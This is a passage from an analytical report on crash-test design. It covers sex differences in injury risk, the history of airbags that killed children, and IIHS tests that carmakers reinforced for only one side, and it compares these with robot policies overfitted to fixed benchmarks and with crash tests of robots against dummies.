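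Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall (2011), in *Vulnerability of female drivers involved in motor vehicle crashes*, used US records from 1998 to 2008 and found that belted women had 47% higher odds of severe injury than belted men in comparable crashes (95% confidence interval 28% to 70%). Jason Forman and colleagues at the University of Virginia then analysed more than 31,000 belted people in nearly 23,000 frontal crashes. They controlled for collision severity, model year, and the person's age, height and body mass index, and found that women's odds of serious injury were 73% higher than men's (Samarrai, 2019, *Study: New Cars Are Safer, But Women Most Likely to Suffer Injury*).

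Those controls leave out the weight of the vehicle and what it collided with. IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021) reports that more than 20% of the men in the crashes studied were in pickups, compared with less than 5% of the women. Men also more often drove the striking vehicle, whose driver is less likely to get hurt.

Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021), in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, therefore compared belted drivers first in all frontal crashes, then only in those where an airbag had deployed and a mismatch between vehicles could not have mattered much. The second group included single-vehicle crashes and crashes between vehicles of similar size.

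The largest attempt so far is *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* by Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026) at NHTSA. They used records from 2000 to 2022 and controlled for up to 22 other variables, including the weight ratio of the vehicles, airbag deployment and intrusion into the cabin. They also included unbelted people and rear-seat passengers.

| Women's odds ratio in frontal crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse |
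|---|---|---|
| Forman and colleagues | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Brumbelow and Jermakian, all crashes | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Brumbelow and Jermakian, similar crashes | 2.2 | 0.98 (excluding limbs) |
| Craig and colleagues | 1.46 | 1.16 (not significant) |

The 0.98 estimate is the best support for the view that vehicles and crashes explain the gap, but it is weak evidence that men and women face equal risk. Its confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 1.7, so it can't rule out a difference as large as the one Forman's team found. It also excludes injuries to the arms and legs, where women's excess injuries are concentrated. Craig and colleagues cite it without that qualification.

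Their own study has a different weakness, which is that much of its data is missing. About 68% of the people in it lacked a value for at least one variable, and 47% lacked the change in speed. The researchers filled the gaps with values from other cases. For all crashes except rollovers, this lowered the odds ratio for moderate or worse injuries from 1.85 to 1.39, so the result depends a good deal on how missing data are handled.

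The direction of the result is harder to dispute. Craig and colleagues fitted 150 models, one for each combination of 25 injury outcomes and six crash types. Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 of the models, and men in none. Chance alone would produce about four significant results in each direction, although the models overlap and so aren't independent. A 2023 version of the study found a roughly even split for individual body regions because it mistakenly left out people with no injury to the region being analyzed.

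The corrected study found that women are at higher risk of moderate injury, but it found no significant difference between women and men in deaths or in serious injuries from frontal crashes. NHTSA announced the study as "proving that women are at higher risk of injury", which is fair for moderate injuries but not for those other outcomes.

Comparing women and men in the same vehicle rules out vehicle choice as an explanation for the difference in risk. Using this method, NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) estimates that women's risk of death is 18.3% higher than men's in vehicles from model years 1960–2009 and 6.3% higher in those from 2010–2020. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) estimates that it is 11.7% higher for 25-year-olds in passenger car crashes between 2010 and 2020.

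Another IIHS analysis, *Comparison of male and female SUV-driver injury rates in similar crashes*, covers belted SUV drivers in head-on crashes from 2017 to 2023. Women were 17% more likely than men to suffer a serious or fatal injury. When the other vehicle was also an SUV, they were 11% more likely, a difference that was not statistically significant. The main controls included vehicle weight and driver age but not crash speed.

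The studies suggest a real physical difference between women and men in moderate injuries, especially to the legs and feet, and a smaller and less certain one in fatal injuries. A smaller dummy may not capture this difference, because Forman's team and Craig and colleagues both found a gap after controlling for height. Jermakian doubts that the small female Hybrid III would reveal anything about lower leg injuries that the male version doesn't.

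### The new female dummy and Euro NCAP's 2026 tests

The THOR-05F is meant to represent women better than the small female Hybrid III. It has three times as many sensors, according to NHTSA's *THOR 5th Percentile Female*, and engineers based its shape and response on female bodies. The US Department of Transportation announced its specifications in November 2025, so carmakers can buy and experiment with it. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that it would be used in new car safety testing no earlier than 2027 or 2028.

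In its 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA still listed the THOR-05F's injury criteria, seating procedure and tests in a range of vehicles as unfinished. Without injury criteria, a chest reading in millimetres can't be translated into a risk of injury. The THOR-05F represents a 5th percentile woman, and NHTSA is collecting data that would help it decide whether it also needs an average-sized female dummy.

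Euro NCAP has kept the older small female dummy but uses it in many more situations. Its 2026 frontal tests combine three body sizes with three speeds:

| Speed | Driver | Front passenger | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 km/h | Small woman | Average man | Full crash |
| 50 km/h | Average man | Small woman | Full crash |
| 50 km/h | Average man | Large man | Sled |
| 56 km/h | Large man | Small woman | Sled |
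| 35 km/h | Average man | Small woman | Simulation |
| 35 km/h | Small woman | Average man | Simulation |
| 56 km/h | Small woman | Large man | Simulation |

A sled test reproduces the deceleration of a crash without destroying a whole car. Ellway and colleagues give cost as the reason for not crashing a car for every combination. The carmaker runs the two sled tests, and if its computer model reproduces them well enough, the simulated results count too. The 35 km/h crash replaces one at 50 km/h, because many injuries occur in fairly mild crashes and older people face about twice the risk that younger people do. The slower crash should encourage carmakers to fit belts and airbags that adapt to the person and the crash.

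Euro NCAP's scoring has moved from the worst case towards the average. Under the old rules, the adult score for each body region came from whichever of the driver and front passenger did worse. Now Euro NCAP adds up the points for each seat, so good protection for one person can offset poor protection for another, but a car can't get five stars if a critical region such as the head or chest scores zero. According to Ellway and colleagues, the full frontal crashes are worth 30 points and the sled tests and simulations together are worth 10. ANCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact* (2026), the Australasian rating programme's version of the protocol, has the same split.

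### The average body, the most vulnerable body or a spread

One option for crash test programmes is to test the average body. This is cheap, makes cars easy to compare and covers the body size closest to that of the most people, but it doesn't measure how quickly protection declines as people get smaller, older or heavier.

Which body is most vulnerable depends on the crash. Older people's ribs break more easily, and shorter people are more prone to head injuries in side crashes. But Euro NCAP's designated worst case for a frontal crash is a large man driving at 56 km/h, because he puts the greatest load on the belt. Testing only one of these bodies leaves the risk to the others unmeasured, and designing for that body could increase their risk. For example, a belt soft enough for a frail chest might let a heavy man hit the steering wheel.

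The most vulnerable body is even harder to identify for a robot than for a car. A car's occupants sit in known positions, usually with belts, whereas a household robot could encounter a toddler on the floor or an elderly person on the stairs. Researchers have started to strike child dummies with robots, but engineers tuned most of these dummies for car crashes, and they may not respond as a child's body would to a blow from a robot arm.

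Testing a range of bodies shows whether protection holds up across sizes and speeds, but it measures expected harm only if each combination is weighted by how often it occurs. The points aren't weighted this way. In ANCAP's version, five simulated or sled-tested combinations share 5 points for the driver, although average-sized men are far more common than very large ones. The range also skips some sizes in between, including the average-sized woman.

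## Airbags designed for unbelted adults and the deaths they caused

Until the late 1990s, US airbags had to protect an average-sized male dummy sitting without a seat belt in a 30 mph crash. Airbags that passed this test saved thousands of adults, but they also killed children in low-speed crashes that the children would otherwise have survived.

The test was part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 208 (FMVSS 208), the US rule on protecting people in frontal crashes. Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, explains that a car had to pass two crashes into a rigid barrier at 30 mph, one with belted dummies in the front seats and one with unbelted dummies. The unbelted test made sense at the time because it put a typical occupant in a severe crash. In the early 1980s, fewer than 15% of people wore seat belts, and the vast majority of those who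 died in crashes were unbelted.

### Why the airbags were so forceful

In a 30 mph barrier crash, the bumper stops at once, but the cabin and the people in it continue at nearly full speed for about 50 milliseconds. The cabin then stops over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds, while an unbelted driver keeps moving towards the steering wheel at close to 30 mph. The airbag therefore has to burst out of its cover and fill completely in less than 50 milliseconds, before the driver starts to leave the seat.

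The airbag also has to absorb a lot of energy. The male dummy weighs 78 kg, so at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) its kinetic energy is ½ × 78 × 13.4², or about 7,000 joules. A seat belt would absorb much of this. Without a belt, the airbag has to absorb far more, so it needs high gas pressure when full and much higher pressure as it starts to open. Small cars made the problem worse because they stop more abruptly, which leaves the airbag less time.

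An airbag's force is greatest in the first two or three inches of its path. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) describes two ways it injures someone that close. In the "punch-out" effect, the airbag's cover hits the person as the airbag bursts through the cover. In the "membrane" effect, the fabric wraps around the person and then moves rapidly into its full shape, taking the head or chest with it.

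Adults in a normal position are too far away for this to happen. An infant in a rear-facing seat is always close to the dashboard, and short drivers often sit close to the wheel. Hard braking before a crash can also throw an unbelted child forward with a force equal to the child's weight. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 183 children killed by passenger airbags. Of these, 115 were unbelted or badly belted in cars that braked before the impact, and 29 were in rear-facing seats. Only eight were wearing both a lap and a shoulder belt.

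Kahane cites laboratory simulations from the 1970s that had already shown engineers the danger to people close to the airbag. But a 1980 NHTSA report still predicted that, on balance, airbags would give small children substantial protection.

### Deaths and lives saved

NHTSA's investigators attributed a death to an airbag if contact with it killed someone in an otherwise survivable crash, which they defined as one that changed the car's speed by less than 25 mph. By January 2009 they had confirmed 296 such deaths: 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Most were in older cars:

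| Deaths from airbags | Model years up to 1997 | Model years from 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Children (passenger airbag) | 162 | 22 |
| Drivers | 83 | 11 |
| Adult passengers | 9 | 4 |

These figures include three unconfirmed cases and leave out eight children killed by driver airbags. The death rate for children was highest in 1995 models, at 0.54 per million vehicle-years, compared with 0.065 in 1998 models.

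By the same date, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 28,244 people, or about 95 for every person they killed. On expected harm summed over everyone, the airbags were an overwhelming success. The sum looks different when it is split by who benefits:

| | Lives saved | Deaths caused | Saved per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 23,127 | 92 | 251 |
| Teenage and adult front passengers | 5,117 | 13 | 394 |
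| Children | no estimate | 191 | – |

Kahane describes NHTSA's estimate as covering drivers and passengers aged 13 or over, so children are counted among those killed by airbags but not among those saved. Airbags must have helped some children in severe crashes, but probably not enough to offset the deaths they caused. In seats with first-generation airbags, 351 children died in frontal crashes between 1990 and 2003, and airbags caused 146 of those deaths in low-speed crashes. To offset those 146 deaths, airbags would have had to save another 146 children, or 42% of those who would have died without them. Airbags work best in head-on impacts, and even there they reduce adult deaths by only 29%. If they had reduced child deaths by that much, about 289 children would have died without airbags, compared with the 351 who died with them.

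In November 1996, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,500 drivers and killed 19. The passenger side looked much worse, with 164 people saved and 32 killed, 31 of them children. A regulator who saw only the total of 1,664 lives saved and 51 lost would have had little reason to change anything.

### The 1997 rule

In April 1995 a Ford engineer, Dr Prasad, argued at an engineering meeting that the unbelted test hindered the development of gentler airbags. He wanted NHTSA to reduce the test speed to 25 mph. NHTSA suggested keeping it at 30 mph but raising the chest acceleration limit from 60 g to 80 g. The American carmakers' association proposed replacing the crash with a sled test, and in March 1997 NHTSA made this an option.

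The sled test kept the 30 mph speed but spread the stop over 125 milliseconds, an average deceleration of about 11 g. Kahane describes a barrier crash as stopping the cabin in 50 to 75 milliseconds, which works out to an average of 18 to 27 g. The gentler stop resembled that of a large 1970s car and gave the airbag more time to work. Carmakers certified about 99% of their models with the sled test by the start of the 1999 model year.

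NHTSA had run 89 laboratory tests to estimate the effects of gentler airbags. It expected them to kill about 44% fewer children, and to increase deaths among properly seated adults by 0.3% to 2.8%. If the increase was near the bottom of that range, the rule would prevent more child deaths than it added adult deaths, but near the top it would presumably add more deaths than it prevented.

Kahane later compared cars certified with the sled test to the models just before them. Between 1998 and 2003, airbags killed 353 children per billion vehicle-years in the older cars and 62 in the newer ones, a reduction of 83%. Driver deaths from airbags were 70% lower. Children's overall risk of dying in a frontal crash, which would also reflect any loss of protection, was 45% lower.

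For drivers, the best estimate is that the overall risk of death in frontal crashes didn't change, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5% reduction to a 4% increase. Kahane's conclusion that the new airbags preserved the old ones' benefits is a little stronger than the data support, because the interval includes every increase that NHTSA had feared. More than 29,000 drivers died in frontal crashes in the older cars, so even a 1% increase would be about 290 deaths, twice the number of children whom airbags killed in those cars.

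It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from lower power. The peak pressure fell by only 13% on average, which seems too little to explain an 83% drop in child deaths. Some makers also changed the type of inflator, moved the airbag further from people, or folded it differently. Comparing the cars over the same years accounts for the general trend towards putting children in the back, but families with newer cars may have been more careful.

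In cars that still had the old airbags, the rate of child deaths fell from 887 per billion vehicle-years in 1990–1997 to 353 in 1998–2003. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* attributes the drop to a campaign to move children to the back seat. In crash records from three states, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the front seat fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001. The campaign lowered expected harm by reducing children's exposure to the airbags, while the redesign lowered it by reducing the severity of the harm.

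### The 2000 rule and its out-of-position tests

Congress told NHTSA in 1998 to improve protection for people of different sizes, belted or not, while minimising the harm from airbags. NHTSA issued the resulting rule in May 2000 and phased it in from September 2003. The rule added tests with the small female dummy and with dummies representing children aged one, three and six.

The new crash tests were only part of it. Carmakers also had to show what happened to people who were "out of position", meaning too close to the airbag when it opened. They could choose between two main approaches:

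- **Suppression.** A weight sensor or similar device turns the passenger airbag off when a child is in the seat. Testers check it with child dummies in child seats, and with unrestrained ones sitting, kneeling, standing or lying on the passenger seat.
- **Low-risk deployment.** The airbag opens gently enough not to cause serious injury. Testers place a child dummy against the dashboard, or the small female dummy against the steering wheel, and fire the airbag at the power it would use in crashes of up to 16 mph.

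The dummies' necks matter a great deal in these tests, because the children had died of head and neck injuries. Kleinberger and colleagues had proposed a neck criterion that adds two kinds of load:

$$N_{ij} = \frac{F_z}{F_{int}} + \frac{M_y}{M_{int}}$$

*F_z* is the force stretching or compressing the neck, and *M_y* is the moment bending it forwards or backwards. Each divisor is a critical value for that size of dummy. Eppinger and colleagues recommended a limit of 1 for the sum, so a neck loaded to half of each critical value is already at the limit, although either load alone would be below it.

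NHTSA estimated that these technologies, if perfectly reliable, could have prevented 95% of the known airbag deaths in low-speed crashes. The agency had no suitable dummy for children aged seven to twelve, so the tests did not cover that age group.

By the end of 2008, NHTSA had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in cars of model year 2004 or later, and the deaths of two drivers and one adult passenger. The result for children is encouraging but doesn't show how much the 2000 rule added. NHTSA's registration figures imply roughly 180 million vehicle-years for these models, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.017 child deaths per million vehicle-years. That is above the rates for the 2002 and 2003 models, 0.009 and 0.012, most of which were built before the rule applied. The tests are still in use, and a later NHTSA rule with the same title, from a 2024 docket, updates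 the child seats used in them.

### The argument over the unbelted test

Most of the argument was about how severe the unbelted test should be, and few people seem to have wanted to abolish it. NHTSA (1998) answered petitions to make the sled test permanent and one that objected to the 1997 rule. By 2000 the carmakers had accepted a return to a barrier crash, but groups still disagreed about its speed. Several safety and consumer groups wanted 30 mph, while carmakers, airbag suppliers, an insurance industry safety organisation and the National Transportation Safety Board wanted 25 mph. Many supporters of the lower speed feared that 30 mph would bring back more powerful airbags.

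NHTSA had leaned towards eventually restoring the 30 mph test. A crash at that speed involves 44% more energy than one at 25 mph, and the agency estimated that 248 to 413 more people could die each year if carmakers did only the minimum needed to pass at 25 mph. It still chose 25 mph as an interim limit.

NHTSA chose 25 mph over 30 mph for the unbelted crash test because the new tests conflicted. In the unbelted test, the small female dummy sits with the seat all the way forward, so the airbag has to open especially quickly to protect it at 30 mph. In the out-of-position test, an airbag that opens quickly could hurt the same dummy. NHTSA didn't know how soon carmakers could satisfy both tests, so it gave priority to the people airbags had been killing. The speed was still 25 mph when Kahane wrote in 2006.

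Rising belt use had changed the case for the unbelted test. According to NHTSA, 14% of drivers wore belts in 1983 and 84% did in 2009. In 2000 the agency calculated that airbags in every car would save more than 3,200 people a year if 67% of people wore belts, but about 2,400 if 85% did, because belts alone would save some of the people airbags would otherwise have saved. In line with this shift, the 2000 rule raised the speed of the belted test with the male dummy to 35 mph from 2007, so belted dummies faced a harder crash than unbelted ones.

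Unbelted occupants were a minority, but they made up about 60% of the people airbags had saved by January 2009. A regulator who sampled ordinary drivers would test almost entirely with belts, but one who sampled the people airbags save would still have a strong reason to test without belts.

### How far the test was to blame

Carmakers could probably have made many airbags gentler and still passed the 30 mph unbelted test, although it might have taken them longer. Ford said in 1995 that this would be impossible or quite difficult. However, NHTSA later crashed a range of cars with redesigned airbags at 30 mph, using unbelted male dummies, and concluded that the vast majority of then-current models would pass with much the same margins as before.

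The more serious fault was that the old standard did not measure harm to someone close to the airbag. A carmaker could make an airbag more violent at two inches without worsening its test result. The extra force helped in the severe test, and no carmaker had to show what that force did to a child.

The case is therefore weak evidence against worst-case testing in general. Firing an airbag at a child dummy placed against the dashboard is itself a worst-case test, and NHTSA added it to fix the problem. It is much stronger evidence against optimising a product for a single extreme scenario, especially if the product can itself cause injuries. NHTSA pointed out that most safety features only absorb energy in a crash, whereas an airbag also adds it. A robot's motors add energy too, so a robot tuned to catch a falling adult might grip a child too hard.

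NHTSA could list a few dangerous positions around two front airbags and test them. This remedy will be harder to copy for household robots, because testers would first have to find out which positions are dangerous.

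## The small overlap crash test and design to the test

The airbag standard measured one severe crash and did not measure the harm outside it. IIHS had a milder form of the same problem. Its "moderate overlap" test, which it had run since 1995, crashed cars at 40 mph into a barrier that overlapped 40% of the front. By 2012 nearly every new car earned the top rating, "good", but people were still dying in frontal crashes in those cars.

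### How IIHS chose the new crash

*Development of a Frontal Small Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation Test*, a 2013 paper on how IIHS chose the crash to test, cites crash records in which 24% of the serious frontal cases in cars with a good rating were small overlap crashes. In these crashes, the car hits something with only the outer edge of its front. In Sweden, they made up 34% of fatal frontal crashes. They are dangerous because they miss the two steel rails that run lengthwise behind the bumper and absorb energy as they crumple. About 20% of the car's width on each side lies outside the rails, and a tree that strikes there drives the front wheel back towards the driver's feet.

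IIHS wanted one test to represent the whole range of small overlap crashes. Its engineers ran 16 crashes with three car models in up to six set-ups, including car against car and four kinds of barrier. The Volvo S60 did best in every set-up it was tested in, and the engineers concluded that a design that worked in one small overlap crash would work in the others. Three models are limited evidence for that conclusion. The only dummy was in the driver's seat, so the crashes couldn't show whether the passenger would be protected too.

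No head or neck reading in the 16 test crashes reached 80% of its limit, although the head is the second most frequently injured part of the body in real small overlap crashes. The engineers think this is partly because the dummy doesn't move as far forward as a person would. IIHS therefore also grades how far the structure intrudes into the cabin and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement.

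In the final test, a car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with the outer quarter of its width on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2012) requires the speed to be within 0.6 mph of the target and the overlap within one percentage point, so results are easy to compare and carmakers know what to prepare for. Claims Journal (2012) listed the first 11 results, all for midsize luxury or near-luxury cars: two good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor.

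Carmakers had a commercial reason to respond. In *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012), dealers reported selling 41% more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before it. But the week before was slow, and the increase was about 16% compared with the second week before the announcement.

### The same crash on the passenger's side

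By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. IIHS engineers had noticed that some cars had new reinforcements only on the left. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes what happened when they took seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side, and ran the crash on the passenger's side:

| Model | Passenger's side | What the engineers found |
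|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Same structural performance; driver dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked symmetrical; substantially more intrusion |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked symmetrical; substantially more intrusion |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly asymmetrical; 10 inches more intrusion; door hinge pillar tore off |
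| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly asymmetrical; 13 inches more intrusion; door opened |

Some of these differences have causes other than design to the test. Those in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between crashes, and the pedals and steering column brace the driver's side of any car. That leaves four models with a clear structural difference between the two sides. In the Forester and the CX-5, the likely cause was stronger or slightly thicker metal on one side, which isn't visible.

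The best evidence of design to the test comes from the older moderate overlap test. When IIHS ran it on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, both did well enough for a good rating. According to Mueller, this was because other organisations run that test in countries where people drive on the left, so carmakers that sell worldwide have to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it had tested only the driver's side. The RAV4's passenger side was weak in that crash.

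Toyota more or less confirmed this in *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*, saying it had improved the driver's side first instead of waiting to re-engineer both sides. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to do so if it meant fixing more vehicles sooner. This was a defensible way to reduce expected harm, because every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. But more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in US frontal crashes in 2014, and a good driver-side rating was little help in judging the risk to passengers.

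### Do the ratings predict deaths?

A carmaker can design to a test and still save lives, if the test resembles the crashes that kill people. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes. They controlled for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for cars rated marginal, though the 5% reduction was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reaching an acceptable rating.

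IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) points out that federal databases don't identify small overlap crashes, so the 12% reduction covers frontal crashes of every kind. If a quarter of the deaths were in small overlap crashes and the whole benefit fell there, deaths in those crashes would have fallen by 48%. That is an upper estimate, since a stronger cabin presumably helps in other crashes too.

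The newest and largest estimate is *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026). They calculated the effectiveness *E* of a good rating as one minus the ratio of two death rates per registered vehicle, that of cars rated good and that of all other rated cars. If the share of cars rated good has risen from *g*₀ to *g*₁ and *D* people died in a year, the number saved is

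$$\text{lives saved} = D\,\frac{E\,(g_1-g_0)}{1-E\,g_1}$$

For example, if *E* is 20% and there is a rise from 10% to 90%, about 195 people survive for every 1,000 who die. The total for five tests from 1999 to 2024 was 48,352 lives saved. More than half came from the moderate overlap test and about 3,600 from the driver-side small overlap test.

The small overlap figure looks too high. Schumacher and colleagues estimated that a good rating is 20% effective for people wearing belts and 25% effective for those without. They compared cars rated good with cars in all three lower grades, which should give a smaller effect than Teoh and Monfort's comparison with those rated poor. If the lower grades were equally common, Teoh and Monfort's results would imply about 7% effectiveness, and the lives saved would be nearer 1,000. The 2026 study didn't control for driver age or vehicle weight, and deaths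 per registered vehicle also depend on how often cars crash. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge the missing controls but regard their estimates as close to the earlier ones.

The earlier evidence for the moderate overlap test also depends on which crashes one counts. Farmer found in 2005 that when a car rated good and a car rated poor collided head-on, the odds of death were 74% lower for the driver of the good car (95% confidence interval 28% to 91%). Across all crashes between such cars, the odds were 34% lower, but the confidence interval included no effect.

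So the ratings predict deaths, and they do it best in crashes similar to the test. Teoh and Monfort's result also covers only drivers, who sit where IIHS had put its dummy. For the passenger-side test, which IIHS added in 2017, the 2026 study estimates an effectiveness of only 3% for belted occupants, and nobody has published a separate analysis of that test.

### Robot policies trained on the test

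A carmaker that designs to the test still has to add steel, which also protects the driver in real crashes. But the developer of a learned policy can train it on the same scenes used to test it, which can raise its score without making it any better elsewhere.

The standard example is LIBERO, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in which a simulated robot arm moves household objects according to written instructions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, note that its test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. They tested three well-known vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which had all scored above 90% on the original benchmark. When they moved the objects or changed the task, success fell to nearly zero in most cases, although π0.5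 still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks with moved objects.

The failures suggest that the robots were repeating memorised movements. When told to put the salad dressing in a basket, a robot reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood, even after the researchers had removed the bottle. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the robot picked up the soup. It made almost the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which varies seven features of the scene, found that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position.

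These benchmarks count completed tasks, not injuries. A robot hand that closes on empty air where a bottle usually stands does no harm in a simulator, but in a kitchen the same motion might injure a child whose fingers are there.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, raise a fair objection to both studies. The altered scenes lie outside what the policies saw in training, so a drop could mean that the policies generalise poorly rather than that developers fitted them to the test. To separate the two explanations, they used CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, in which a robot tries to complete five instructions in a row. The blocks on the table start anywhere within a certain range in training, but always in the same places in the official test. The researchers drew new positions from the training range and changed nothing else. The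 average number of instructions completed fell from 4.17 to 3.14 for X-VLA, the best of three policies, and by 0.75 and 0.50 for the other two. Later policies lost more, as one would expect if developers had gradually tuned their policies to the fixed positions.

They also built deliberately crude policies to see how high such policies could score. One had only about 90 million parameters and couldn't process written instructions, so it looked up each LIBERO task by number. It came within one percentage point of the best published result in three of the four groups of tasks. On SimplerEnv, a benchmark that simulates real robot set-ups, they trained small policies on demonstrations recorded under conditions very close to those of the official test. These policies succeeded in 91 of 96 runs, compared with 92 for a far larger model with broad training. This resembles the RAV4's left-side reinforcement,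 except that nobody could tell from the scores which policy had the broader training.

Newer policies do better when test conditions change. *APT* (2026) reports 96.1% success on the original LIBERO and, on LIBERO-Plus, 93.6% with changed lighting, 80.1% with a changed layout and 63.1% with a changed robot starting position. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports similar figures, with 69.7% for a changed camera. The collapse seen in 2025 is therefore no longer typical of the best policies. Some of the gain may be real robustness, but LIBERO-Plus is now public too, so developers can tune to it in the same way.

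A car's structure also stays the same after the test, whereas a developer can change a robot's policy overnight. Even an unchanged model can perform differently at another setting. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), one model completed 74.4% of LIBERO tasks at a very high level of reasoning effort and 21.9% at a low one. A maker that tested the robot at the higher level and shipped it at the lower one, perhaps to make it respond faster, would be selling it in a configuration that had not been tested.

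### Hidden, rotating and randomised tests

Keeping the test secret, the obvious remedy, may achieve little by itself. When Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions for LIBERO from the official generator, the scores of three policies changed by less than one percentage point. A hidden test drawn from the same narrow source would not have revealed the problem. The hidden scenes have to cover a wider range than the public ones, and someone has to choose that range.

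IIHS has used random selection instead of secrecy. In the roof test it ran until 2022, engineers chose the driver's or passenger's side at random, according to IIHS's *Roof Strength Test Protocol* (2022). If the roof looked asymmetrical, they picked the side likely to be weaker, so a maker gained nothing from visibly reinforcing one side. IIHS considered choosing a random side for the small overlap test too, according to *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, but a car with one good side and one poor side would have had an even chance of either rating. IIHS chose to crash both sides, and since 2024 it has given a single rating equal to the lower of the two results. This requires an extra car but keeps the ratings comparable.

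IIHS also replaces tests once nearly every car passes. In its harder 2021 side test, only one of 20 small SUVs earned a good rating, though all 20 had earned one in the original test. Replacing a test makes old and new ratings hard to compare, because "good" no longer means the same thing. A scoring change can have the same effect. When IIHS revised the scoring of its updated moderate overlap test, the overall ratings of 13 of nearly 90 vehicles changed. Manufacturers also adapt to new tests quickly. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars in the official passenger-side test earned a good rating, and Mueller told The Truth About Cars (2017) that some manufacturers "were paying attention" to the earlier research crashes.

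The case for testing robot policies on fixed scenes is mainly statistical. Suppose one policy succeeds in 475 of 500 runs and another in 480. If each policy was tested on its own random scenes, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the one-point gap means very little. If both were tested on the same scenes, and the second succeeded wherever the first did and in five more, the standard error is about 0.45 points and the gap is statistically significant. Partly for this reason, *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, tests every policy on the same 90 scenes, 50 of them like the training scenes and 40 altered.

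Testers can keep most of this advantage by drawing new scenes for each round and giving every policy in the round the same ones. They could also add scenes in which an optimiser has placed the hazards. Scores from different rounds would not be directly comparable, but a tester with a simulator can rerun last year's policies on this year's scenes for the price of the computing, provided that the developers hand over the old versions. IIHS can't cheaply crash last year's cars again whenever it changes a test. With the same access to developers' software, the tester could also rerun a policy after every update. On physical robots each rerun takes hours of somebody's time, so testers would probably have to save reruns for the larger updates.

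## Crash tests of robots with adult and child dummies

A software update can change where a robot moves but not how heavy or hard it is, so a test of what happens when the robot hits someone is still valid after the update as long as the top speed stays the same. Researchers have run such tests with the car industry's dummies and injury criteria, starting at the German Aerospace Center (DLR).

### Why the heaviest robots don't score much higher

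Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007), in *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*, used the crash laboratory of the German automobile club, ADAC. They drove DLR's lightweight arm, which weighs about 15 kg, into an average-sized male Hybrid III dummy at up to 2 m/s. They tested only rigid frontal blows and left out sharp edges. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009), a later summary, reports that every reading fell in the lowest quarter of the range that Euro NCAP rates best. A volunteer then took blows to the chest at up to 2.7 m/s and to the head at up to 1.5 m/s, and was unhurt.

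The team had calculated from the first tests that, above a certain robot mass, extra weight would not raise the Head Injury Criterion (HIC). They checked this with industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg. Each crash at a certified laboratory cost up to 1,000 euros, so they struck a simplified head they had built, which gave the same readings as the dummy's. *Injury Evaluation of Human-Robot Impacts*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, reports HIC scores below about 70 for all the robots at speeds up to 2 m/s. The 235 kg and 2,350 kg robots scored almost the same. The heaviest robot reached 135 at 2.9 m/s and 246 at 3.7 m/s, far below the US limit of 700 for cars.

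A simple model explains why the extra mass makes so little difference. Treat the head and the robot as two masses with a spring between them. The largest force during the blow is then

$$F_{max} = v\sqrt{K\,\frac{M_R M_H}{M_R+M_H}}$$

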